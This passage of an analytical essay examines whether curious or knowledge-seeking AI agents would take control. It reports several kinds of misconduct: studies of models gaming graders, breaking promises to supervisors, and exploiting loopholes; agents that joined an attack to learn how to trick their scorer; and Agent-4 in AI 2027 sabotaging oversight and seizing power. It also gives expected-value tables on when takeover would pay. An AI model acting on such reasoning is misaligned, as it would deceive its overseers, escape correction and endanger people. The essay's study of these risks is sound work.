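| Use the magnet | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits | 7 |
| Blow up the town | 3 bits | 3 bits | 7 |

The knowledge-seeking agent blows up the town. Each world would produce its own kind of rubble with certainty, while the agent gives each kind a 1/8 chance, so the gain is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The harm doesn't count against this option because the sum has no term for it.

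With more time, the agent would also consider what it could learn from the town later. Three harmless tests that each halved the possibilities would yield the same 3 bits and leave the town available for study. So the agent could have a reason to spare the town, but only because the town is a source of data.

### How it differs from other kinds of curiosity

An entropy-seeking agent maximises its uncertainty about what it will see next, as the third column of the table shows. Like agents rewarded for prediction error, it watches the static. In an interview with MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, Orseau concedes that the first knowledge-seeking agent had the same flaw (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013). Information gain avoids this flaw because it leaves out noise in the world and counts only the agent's ignorance of which world it is in, as *Universal Reinforcement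 Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains.

The last column shows the values for an agent that gathers information only as a means to something else. Suppose iron ore is worth 80 and a mine costs 24 to dig. With a 1-in-8 chance of iron, digging has an expected return of only 10, so the agent would leave the ground alone and earn nothing. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before deciding. The magnet and the explosion would each reveal iron one time in eight and allow a profit of 56, so each is worth 56/8 = 7. The drill is worth nothing, because even if it revealed a heavy mineral, the chance of iron would rise only to 1 in 4, and digging would still lose money on average.

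This agent prefers the magnet if it costs less than the explosives, even though the magnet yields the least information of the three tests. Like the knowledge-seeking agent, it gives no weight to harm, but it loses interest in geology once it knows enough to get its iron.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, ask how closely curiosity rewards in machine learning resemble human curiosity. They suggest separating curiosity from richer experiences such as wonder, in which a person also admires what they don't yet understand. A reward for information gain includes nothing like admiration. A geologist who wants to know what lies under a town usually cares about the people living there too. A designer could add such concern to the knowledge-seeking agent by penalizing harm, but the town's safety would then depend on the penalty, not on the agent's curiosity.

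### A goal that is hard to fake

Knowledge has one advantage over reward as a goal, which is that an agent seeking knowledge has no lasting reason to falsify its own observations. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* imagines agents with a "delusion box", a device that lets them rewrite their observations before receiving them. An agent that wants reward sets the device to show the maximum reward forever. If its reward without the device would average half the maximum, it does this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the device exists. An agent that wants to predict correctly uses the device to make its observations predictable. An agent that wants knowledge learns nothing from this, because it already knows whatever it would program the device to show.

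Ring and Orseau argue for these claims without fully proving them, but their reasoning is persuasive. Orseau told MIRI that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he admitted some doubt. The same property makes the agent hard to satisfy, because an agent that can't settle for an imitation of discovery will be interested in every part of the real world that it doesn't yet understand.

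Orseau and colleagues also proved that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, so it needn't try every harmful experiment to know the result. They proved that it avoids inescapable traps as well, because a trapped agent has nothing more to learn. Both behaviors serve the agent's own learning and protect other people only by accident. The agent could still prefer a harmful experiment over every other option if it couldn't predict the result.

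### What happens to an agent that explores enough

An agent can only avoid the dangers it has reason to expect. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that seek reward but explore enough to be sure of eventually acting as well as possible. Let V* be the reward that the best policy could expect from the agent's present position, and V the reward that the agent's own policy can expect. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world,

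> V* − V → 0 as time passes, with probability 1.

This standard is weaker than it looks, because an agent that falls into a pit can still meet it by doing as well as any agent could from there.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true world contains no "heaven", meaning no way to keep reward close to the maximum forever. They prove that, under this assumption, any event will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. The paper's title refers to the case in which the event is the agent's own destruction. They call the agent incapacitated if it permanently loses every opportunity to get itself destroyed, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before that happened.

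The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after a certain number of attempts.
2. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world one more attempt would bring maximum reward forever.
3. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it can't give up. It has to try every computable course of action again and again, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
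4. If one of these has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero.

With a 1% danger each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The theorem would also apply if the event were the death of everyone in a city, provided the deaths showed up in the agent's observations. Either the deaths would eventually happen, or the agent would permanently lose the opportunity to cause them. The second outcome could be good, for instance if people had cut off the agent's access to anything dangerous.

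The theorem covers agents that mix reward with curiosity. One is Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes as an agent whose inquisitiveness distracts it from reward. Inq explores in bursts, as a knowledge-seeking agent would, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. The theorem doesn't directly cover the pure knowledge-seeking agent, which has no outside reward. It also assumes unlimited time, so it gives no estimate of how soon a disaster would happen.

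The theorem does not apply to an agent without the guarantee, such as AIXI. Cohen and colleagues give an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never changes. At the start, the agent does best to press the second button once and stay with it if it gives a reward, because this plan has an expected value of 0.5875 (later rewards count for less). But if the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

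Cohen and colleagues propose a safer kind of curiosity in an agent called Mentee. Instead of experimenting on the world by itself, it explores only by handing control to a mentor, who could be a human expert. It is more likely to do this when the expected information gain is higher. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. However, the mentor must be trusted not to cause a disaster, and the agent isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

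### Would a curious AI spare humanity?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he planned to make its systems safe by making them as curious and truthful as possible. His reason was that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than people. He preferred this plan to programming an AI with morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

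Musk still held this view in October 2026. He told his biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview that a curious AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026, in Chinese). He said it would watch people from a distance without trying to rule them, roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He also said that AI might still threaten human survival.

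The formal definition gives this idea some support. An agent that plans over a long lifetime loses every future observation of whatever it destroys. Earth has the only known life. Human culture is open-ended for many observers, so nobody can list in advance what people will invent. Interfering with people would also spoil some of the data. A knowledge-seeking agent would therefore have a reason to leave people alone that an agent designed to maximize paperclips would lack.

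But this reason has nothing to do with people's welfare. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander remarks that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group for the other half, and the formula for information gain would permit either.

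Studying people also doesn't require keeping them alive. Alexander suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations. The simulations might not be good enough, but even then, any one source of information yields less as the agent learns from it. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives 1 bit of information when the odds are even, but only 0.08 bits on average once the agent is 99% sure of it. A superintelligence might eventually understand human culture completely and find nothing new in it, like the alien studying aircraft designs in Hughes and colleagues' example. Curiosity would then protect people least from the most capable systems, which could do them the most harm.

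Musk's comparison with the planets also leaves out the most important alternatives. Mars today may well be duller than Earth, but a powerful agent would compare leaving people alone with the most informative use of the same matter and energy. Alexander imagines an AI that replaces people with a more interesting species, or takes the Earth apart to build a giant particle accelerator. Nobody knows how to calculate whether either would yield more information than eight billion people, but Musk's plan would work only if people were more informative than every alternative and remained so indefinitely.

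Alexander also doubts that developers could instil the right kind of curiosity, because training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and several different goals could produce that behaviour. One AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and eventually empty the solar system to be certain of the answer. Another might value complexity and replace people with random noise. The exact definition of knowledge-seeking avoids both outcomes. Noise yields no information, and Orseau distinguishes seeking knowledge from seeking perfect prediction, which an agent could achieve by entering a trap where nothing ever changes. Both examples are therefore failures to instil the goal rather than faults in the goal itself.

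The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that making an AI maximally curious is essentially as hard as giving it good values. If so, a developer who could make an AI maximally curious would do better to try to give it good values instead. That work also needs staff, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there.

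Even if Musk were right about survival, the plan would not prevent a takeover. Humans could survive the way chimpanzees in a reserve do, with someone else deciding where they may live. Musk seems to accept this. According to Huxiu, he doubts that people could keep final control over machines far more intelligent than themselves.

### Investigating without curiosity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI most likely wouldn't want knowledge for its own sake (*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Any capable agent has to investigate things it doesn't understand. People do this partly because discovery feels good, but an agent could instead decide what to investigate by estimating how useful the information would be.

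One objection is that some discoveries look worthless beforehand. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and find buried treasure, even though no calculation about that patch would have justified digging. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could notice from past cases that investigating odd things is sometimes useful. It could then adopt a policy of checking them whenever doing so takes little effort, and refine the policy with experience.

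They also think calculation would work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science and often misleads people. People happily believed stories about Thor throwing lightning bolts, while students find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful. An AI that started with a drive to explore might therefore replace it with something more efficient.

An AI that lacked the emotion of curiosity wouldn't choose to acquire it either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that it would enjoy being curious, but it would refuse the change because it would then make fewer cubes. They compare this to offering a person a pill that would make them delight in opening car doors. The pill wouldn't help them buy groceries, and they might spend all day opening and closing the door.

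Yudkowsky and Soares caution that "most likely" in this argument doesn't mean "guaranteed", and that language models might end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An AI rewarded for exploring early in training might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that these instincts would not match human curiosity.

The best reply is that seeking knowledge for its own sake can find things that a calculation based on reward would miss. The theory of AIXI shows how. A reward-seeking AIXI already considers the value of information when it plans, but Leike and Hutter point out that it explores too little to overcome the bias in its starting beliefs. In the two-button example, if the second button began to give reward at step 200, an agent that had given up at step 100 would never find out. An agent called BayesExp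 fixes this by adding a knowledge-seeking part to AIXI. When it could gain more information than a set threshold, it explores for a while as a knowledge-seeking agent would, and otherwise it pursues reward. The threshold falls over time, so the agent keeps investigating smaller and smaller uncertainties.

This gives designers, but not AIXI, a reason to add curiosity. AIXI estimates that it already explores the right amount and that exploring more would reduce its reward. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that exploring enough to secure the guarantee has terrible consequences in a dangerous world. So Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, that intelligence alone needn't produce a love of knowledge, still holds. It counts against Musk's hope, if that hope relies on intelligence to make an AI curious about people, and against the assumption that any AI capable of great research must want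 knowledge without limit.

Real systems can't do these ideal calculations, so their designers may still decide to build curiosity in. Krenn and Champion believe that recreating traits such as curiosity is essential to autonomous science, even if machines can't reproduce all of them. They leave open whether surprise must be designed in or might emerge as a system pursues other aims. A machine could have curiosity alongside other goals, as human scientists do, so their proposal doesn't require an agent that wants only knowledge.

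## The argument from seeking knowledge to taking control

The ideal knowledge-seeking agent would blow up a town if that were the best way to learn what lies under it. Real research systems are a long way from that agent, and the argument that one of them would take control of the world needs several steps. Written out, it has six premises:

1. Training an AI system for open-ended research gives it knowledge, or research progress, as a final goal.
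2. No amount of knowledge satisfies that goal.
3. Computing power, instruments and energy help the system to achieve it.
4. People can interrupt the system, or they hold things it needs.
5. The system is able to take control from them.
6. Nothing else the system values forbids this.

If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 53%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%. These calculations are easy to misuse, because anyone can make a danger look small by splitting the argument for it into more steps. The argument also describes only one route to takeover. A system built to seek high reward instead of knowledge might need computing power just as much.

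### Does research training produce a love of knowledge?

Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a simple policy, little more than a table of possible actions for each prompt, with a reward that depended only on the quality of the action. A trait that played no part in the reward became more common if it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones. They tracked these changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If attempts become more common in proportion to the reward they earn, then

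> change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures the trait in each attempt, w is the attempt's reward, and w̄ is the average reward. The covariance, Cov, is positive when attempts with higher z tend to have higher rewards.

Suppose a tenth of a model's attempts at research tasks include some investigation that nobody asked for. If those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 and the others earn 0.5, the covariance between extra investigation and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the overall average reward is 0.51. The share of attempts with extra investigation then rises from 10% to about 11.8% in one round. If the extra investigation wastes time and those attempts earn only 0.4, the share falls to about 8.2%.

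So training a system on research could reinforce curiosity, but only where curiosity increases the reward within the period that the reward covers. A reward for the next benchmark score discourages inquiry that becomes useful years later. Even if the system does develop a habit of investigating, that doesn't mean it has knowledge as a final goal.

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns a different possible final goal: reward itself. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs, and these scores determine the model's reward. The model might learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. Normally nobody can tell the difference, because both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

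Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that graders like one way of writing a loop in code and that OpenAI's leadership likes another. For the second copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. They chose this roundabout method because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, defines the result in terms of a feature f, such as one style of loop:

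> Grader gap = (rate of f when the grader supposedly wants f) − (rate of f when the grader supposedly wants the opposite)

In both cases the documents give the rival authority the opposite preference. A model that sides with the grader therefore has a large positive gap, while one that sides with the developer has a negative gap.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour widened on average over 14 coding evaluations as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

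Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
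| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that graders reward honesty, and far less honest when it had learned the opposite. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it expected graders to reward.

These results count against assuming that a system trained to do research will come to value research, but they don't rule it out. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. A model whose goal was knowledge might seek its grader's approval to avoid being retrained.

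The finding may also not generalize. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too different from o3's for a fair comparison, but the claim needs outside checks of this kind.

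### What varied training might favour

In theory, there is some reason to expect reward-seeking to grow as training environments become more varied. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a habit that works only there can be practiced in all 10,000. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be practiced in just ten. A strategy that works everywhere, such as finding out what the grader rewards and doing it, can still improve with practice across all 10,000 attempts.

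*Physics of RL*, a forum post, turns this idea into a toy model. It classes each attempt as reward-seeking or not, and tracks how often each kind occurs, how well it scores, how quickly it improves and how much of that improvement carries over to other environments. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker.

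Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. The debate about why traits spread has so far been mostly qualitative, so such measurements could help test arguments like the one in *Physics of RL*.

If variety does favour reward-seeking, self-generated curricula might favour it too, since they are meant to supply an endless variety of tasks. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested a system that sets its own tasks. *Physics of RL* comes closest, noting that a curriculum of increasingly hard environments seems to lead to the same conclusions. The effect would also depend on the grader. Absolute Zero checks its puzzles by running code, so a model has little to gain from thinking about the checker instead of the puzzle. It has far more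 to gain when a language model judges its research, because a paper can get a high score without being right. Open-ended research relies heavily on such judgements, so the danger of reward-seeking may be greatest there.

Experiments with faulty graders are consistent with this. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models through four games with deliberate loopholes, including one in which the model could influence its own evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. That alone doesn't make them reward-seekers, since a model can learn a trick without considering what its grader rewards. But exploiting loopholes and reward-seeking may be connected. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat, its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33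 for the original.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour because they all lead to good scores, but says these motives are far from certain to arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable in that setting. The model can then exploit the loophole without learning to ignore what developers want. Højmark and colleagues regard inoculation prompting as a partial remedy.

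Seeking information as a means to another goal is easy to mistake for curiosity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research found that the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick it (Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents went to great lengths to obtain this information, as a curious agent might, but they sought it to get a passing score.

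The investigation covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had led them to act and reason that way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked AI companies to investigate this after the most serious incidents. Until they do, the claim that research training instils a love of knowledge remains the least supported part of the argument.

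### Minsky's machine and the question that ends

The best-known story about a research machine taking over comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Minsky suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might end up taking over all the resources of Earth to build supercomputers to help it succeed.

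In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without causing a catastrophe. This doesn't refute Minsky, whose point was about a machine with no goal except the proof. People set the problem for the systems that worked on it, and nobody has shown that those systems pursued a proof for its own sake. The episode does illustrate that a finite question can be settled, so a machine whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis would now have achieved it.

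An agent might not stop even after it achieves its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check again and again that there really are 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if the agent had nothing better to do and checking had no downside, it would never have a reason to stop.

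Finite goals are much safer if the machine loses something by using resources, and a developer can arrange that. Suppose a correct proof is worth 1,000 units to a machine, there is a 1% chance that its proof contains an error, and each check finds nine errors in ten, which the machine can then fix. The first check is worth about 9 units, the second 0.9, the third 0.09 and the fourth 0.009. If the resources used in each check count as a loss of 0.05 units, the machine runs three checks and stops.

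Open-ended research has no such finishing point, because answers tend to raise new questions. But an agent with a goal it can never complete won't necessarily devote everything to it. Human scientists never run out of questions either, and most of them still spend time on other things. The lack of an endpoint doesn't determine how much an agent would give up for more knowledge, which depends on how it values each addition.

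Some inquiries are also finite, even if many other questions remain unanswered. In the example of the eight minerals under a town, the formal agent could gain at most 3 bits, after which it would have nothing left to gain. Developers could likewise give a research system a narrow question and a deadline, but this would limit its task without changing its final goal. If training had already given the system the goal of gaining knowledge in general, the deadline would be another obstacle to that goal.

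### Why a researcher would want more of everything

The next step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, even this robot would resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because doing so would help it play better chess.

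Bostrom develops the idea into a thesis about five kinds of means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

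Acquiring resources is the most important of the five for takeover. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. A probe that builds copies of itself could gradually colonise much of the universe after a single launch. Because the agent would need so few resources to start, expansion could be worthwhile even if it cared only about a small region of space. It could use the extra resources to build defences or calculate better plans. An agent that wanted to know as many decimals of pi as possible could use all the available matter and energy.

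The philosopher David Thorstad has objected to arguments of this kind, including in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). He argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, let alone pursue it so far that humanity loses control. Anyone who claims it will needs a separate argument. For example, most people would find a million dollars useful for almost any purpose, but very few rob banks to get it.

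An example with invented numbers shows how large that step can be. Suppose a research system could gain 100 units of knowledge by cooperating with people. It would gain 10,000 if it seized control, but if it tried and failed, it would gain only 1 before people shut it down.

| How the system values knowledge | Cooperate | Seize control | Try and fail | Takeover is the better bet if its chance of success is above |
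|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |
| By the logarithm of the amount | 2 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| In proportion, up to a limit of 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | never |

No amount of knowledge would satisfy the goal of either system in the first two rows, but one would take a gamble with a 2% chance of success and the other would refuse one with a 49% chance. So an insatiable goal is dangerous mainly if the system values each further unit of knowledge nearly as much as the last. Nobody knows which row, if any, would describe a real system.

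In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives a different argument against the thesis. Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. Gallow finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards choices that keep more options open later. It would have no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

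This is a good reply to anyone who argues from complete ignorance about what an AI would want. It is weaker against the argument about knowledge, which doesn't start from random desires. If we know a system wants scientific knowledge, we can see that telescopes and computers would help it without a theorem about all possible goals. Thorstad's objection is stronger here, because we could know what the system wants and still not know how far it would go to get it.

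Bostrom also limits his strong conclusions to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He notes that an agent without an easy way to turn matter into something useful may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes, and that one that arrives late may find that others have already taken what it could reach. He admits that nobody fully understands how the presence of other powerful agents would change the reasoning. Even unlimited expansion needn't lead to conflict, since a system could build laboratories on uninhabited asteroids with people's permission. Conflict arises if people refuse, or if the system expects them to.

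### What people can interrupt

People can switch a research system off, cut its budget, or retrain it to pursue a different goal. They also own the data centres and power stations. According to Bostrom, an agent whose goal is to calculate pi would have reason to eliminate threats to itself and its goal, and humans might be both threats and a source of raw material.

How much an interruption matters depends on the system's exact goal. The formal knowledge-seeking agent values only information it gains itself, so shutdown would cost it all future value. A system whose goal was for research to progress, no matter who made the discoveries, could accept being replaced by a better researcher and might even help build the replacement. Bostrom makes the related point that software agents that can copy themselves needn't care about any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries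 on.

Such a system would still object if people retrained it to have different goals or decided to slow research, because progress would suffer by its standards. This conflict is narrower than a general refusal to be shut down, and it would likely arise over decisions about training and the pace of research, which AI companies make routinely.

For a long time, people may also be the best means a system has of gaining knowledge. They build instruments, run experiments that robots can't, and want many of the same answers, so the system would have good reasons to cooperate with them. Bostrom warns against relying on these reasons, because they last only as long as the circumstances do. An agent built to calculate decimals of pi, for example, would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to calculate more of them by destroying humanity. The warning is fair, but it applies to an agent with a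 single goal and nothing to weigh against it.

### Being able to do it

A system might have good reason to take control and still be unable to. Being good at research doesn't make a system good at politics or war, just as a brilliant mathematician could be bad at both. One reply is that superhuman research would cover the relevant subjects. A system that could make discoveries in computer security, robotics and psychology would understand a good deal about how to defeat people, and one that did research on AI could use the results to become more capable.

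An AI system trying to take control would also face opposition from other AI systems. By the time one system could outwit unaided humans, people would have others to help them, perhaps of similar ability. Whether those systems helped would depend on their goals. If rival companies train their models in much the same way, the models may share the same flaws, and a defending system with the same unwanted goal as the attacker would be little help. But two systems that each sought knowledge for themselves would compete for the same computers.

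A system's chance of success affects whether it has a reason to attack, as well as whether an attack would work. In the table above, a system that values knowledge by its logarithm has a reason to attack at a 51% chance of success but not at 49%. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how the same system will behave when it is stronger. Security measures can stop an attempt, and by making success less likely, they can also make the attempt not worth trying.

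### Whether other values would forbid it

The argument works only if the system's desire for knowledge would override everything else. Curiosity alone doesn't make that happen, as human scientists show. Many of them want knowledge for its own sake but also accept rules about experiments on people, mostly without feeling that the rules are imposed on them from outside. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, and developers train them to be honest and avoid harm, so a model that became curious would probably acquire other values too.

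Those values needn't be absolute to prevent a takeover. Suppose the system in the first row of the table also counts any attempt to seize control as a loss of 5,000 units. It would then try only if its chance of success were above 51%, rather than 1%. If it counted the attempt as a loss of 10,000, it would never try. A strict rule would have the same effect however large the prize, but a penalty works only if it outweighs the prize. Almost any fixed penalty might be too small to deter a superintelligence that expected a galaxy's worth of discoveries.

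Bostrom's other main claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. This implies that developers can't count on an intelligent system being wise or kind, but it doesn't rule that out. Bostrom accepts that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but thinks one that values only decimals of pi would probably be easier to build.

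It is more troubling that a value can look firm when it isn't. In the test with the promise, the late version of o3 was honest 91% of the time after it had learned that graders reward honesty. An observer who saw only that behavior could have mistaken it for a firm value. Højmark and colleagues worry that further training may only teach such a model what its graders reward in particular settings, without changing its goals. The versions they tested had no safety training, so the results don't show how a finished product would behave. But they do show why good behavior under supervision isn't enough for a developer to establish that a system has a restraining value.

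A restraining value also has to survive further changes. A research system that rewrites its own code or learns from its own experience could lose that value, as the customer-service agent did after its lucky refund. Developers could reduce this risk by testing for the value after every change, but the tests would have to work even if the model were trying to pass them.

Even if the claim about curiosity is wrong, values that forbid takeover could still fail in a system with no interest in knowledge. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how motives centred on scoring well might lead to human disempowerment, though it calls its analysis inherently speculative. For instance, a system that wanted high scores might try to seize control of whatever produces them.

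### The research-driven AI of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, gives the most detailed description of an AI that values research progress. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of systems to automate AI research. The fourth, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI capabilities, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint, much as a chief executive might treat regulations.

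OpenBrain has Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 designs it to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. The scenario then has two endings. In one, the company finds enough evidence of this to shut Agent-4 down and starts again with models that are easier to monitor. In the other, the company keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI systems win people's trust, gain control of the economy and the military, and kill nearly everyone in 2030. They then cover the Earth with data centres, laboratories and particle colliders, and carry out extremely successful research.

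All six premises hold in that second ending. Agent-4's goal has no endpoint, people control the computers and could retrain it, and its successors become powerful enough to act without people's permission. Most of the reasons given for the goal itself are in a supplement about what advanced AI systems might want. It lists several possibilities: the goals in the developers' written specification, the goals the developers intended, a distorted version of either, reward, and things that merely accompanied success in training, such as making progress or acquiring resources. The supplement expresses great uncertainty about which of these, or which mixture, will turn out to be right. The scenario had to give Agent-4 some goal, and the one it uses is a plausible choice from that list.

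The evidence from 2026 supports part of that choice. A model that aims to succeed at tasks and treats other instructions as obstacles resembles the late version of o3, which broke its promise when it had learned that graders reward finishing the task. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that such a model would also aim to advance AI research for its own sake. If Agent-4's only goal were to succeed at its tasks, its world might contain many graders and very little scientific equipment, such as particle colliders.

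In December 2025, an update to AI 2027's forecasting model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original model had. The update concerned how fast AI would improve, so it has no bearing on whether a system like Agent-4 would come to value research.

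## The argument that creative search cannot be controlled

Agent-4 is dangerous because of its goals, but another argument for concern applies even when no part of the search has goals. People use open-ended search because it finds things they didn't foresee, and nobody can check in advance that an unforeseen thing is safe. The search might find a recipe for a poison, or it might find an agent with its own goals, which could lead to a takeover even though the search wasn't aimed at one.

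*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a basic tension between creativity and control. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman wrote it after helping, between them, to develop open-ended search methods such as novelty search, MAP-Elites and Go-Explore.

### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that are easily confused. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, which normally includes not hurting anyone. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, the agent incentives are what those agents try to achieve. Harm can arise wherever any two of these differ.

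One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designer wants clean floors but rewards the robot for collecting dirt, so the robot may discover that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. Even with a better reward, the robot might learn a crude substitute, such as picking up anything small and loose. That would work well in training, but in a house with jewellery on the floor, the robot would pick up the jewellery too.

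In most machine learning, the explicit incentive is a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. Someone hoping for general intelligence might reward simulated creatures for surviving and reproducing, because evolution produced intelligence that way. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to an economic regulator, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. They expect the indirectness to make safety harder.

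### Evolution as a case study

Evolution had no designer, but for comparison Ecoffet and colleagues treat it as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with benefit or intelligence. The agent incentives are human desires, such as the hunger and sexual desire that led our ancestors to eat and have children. These desires only stand in for survival and reproduction, and they can fail to serve them when conditions change. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, and people use contraception to have sex without having children.

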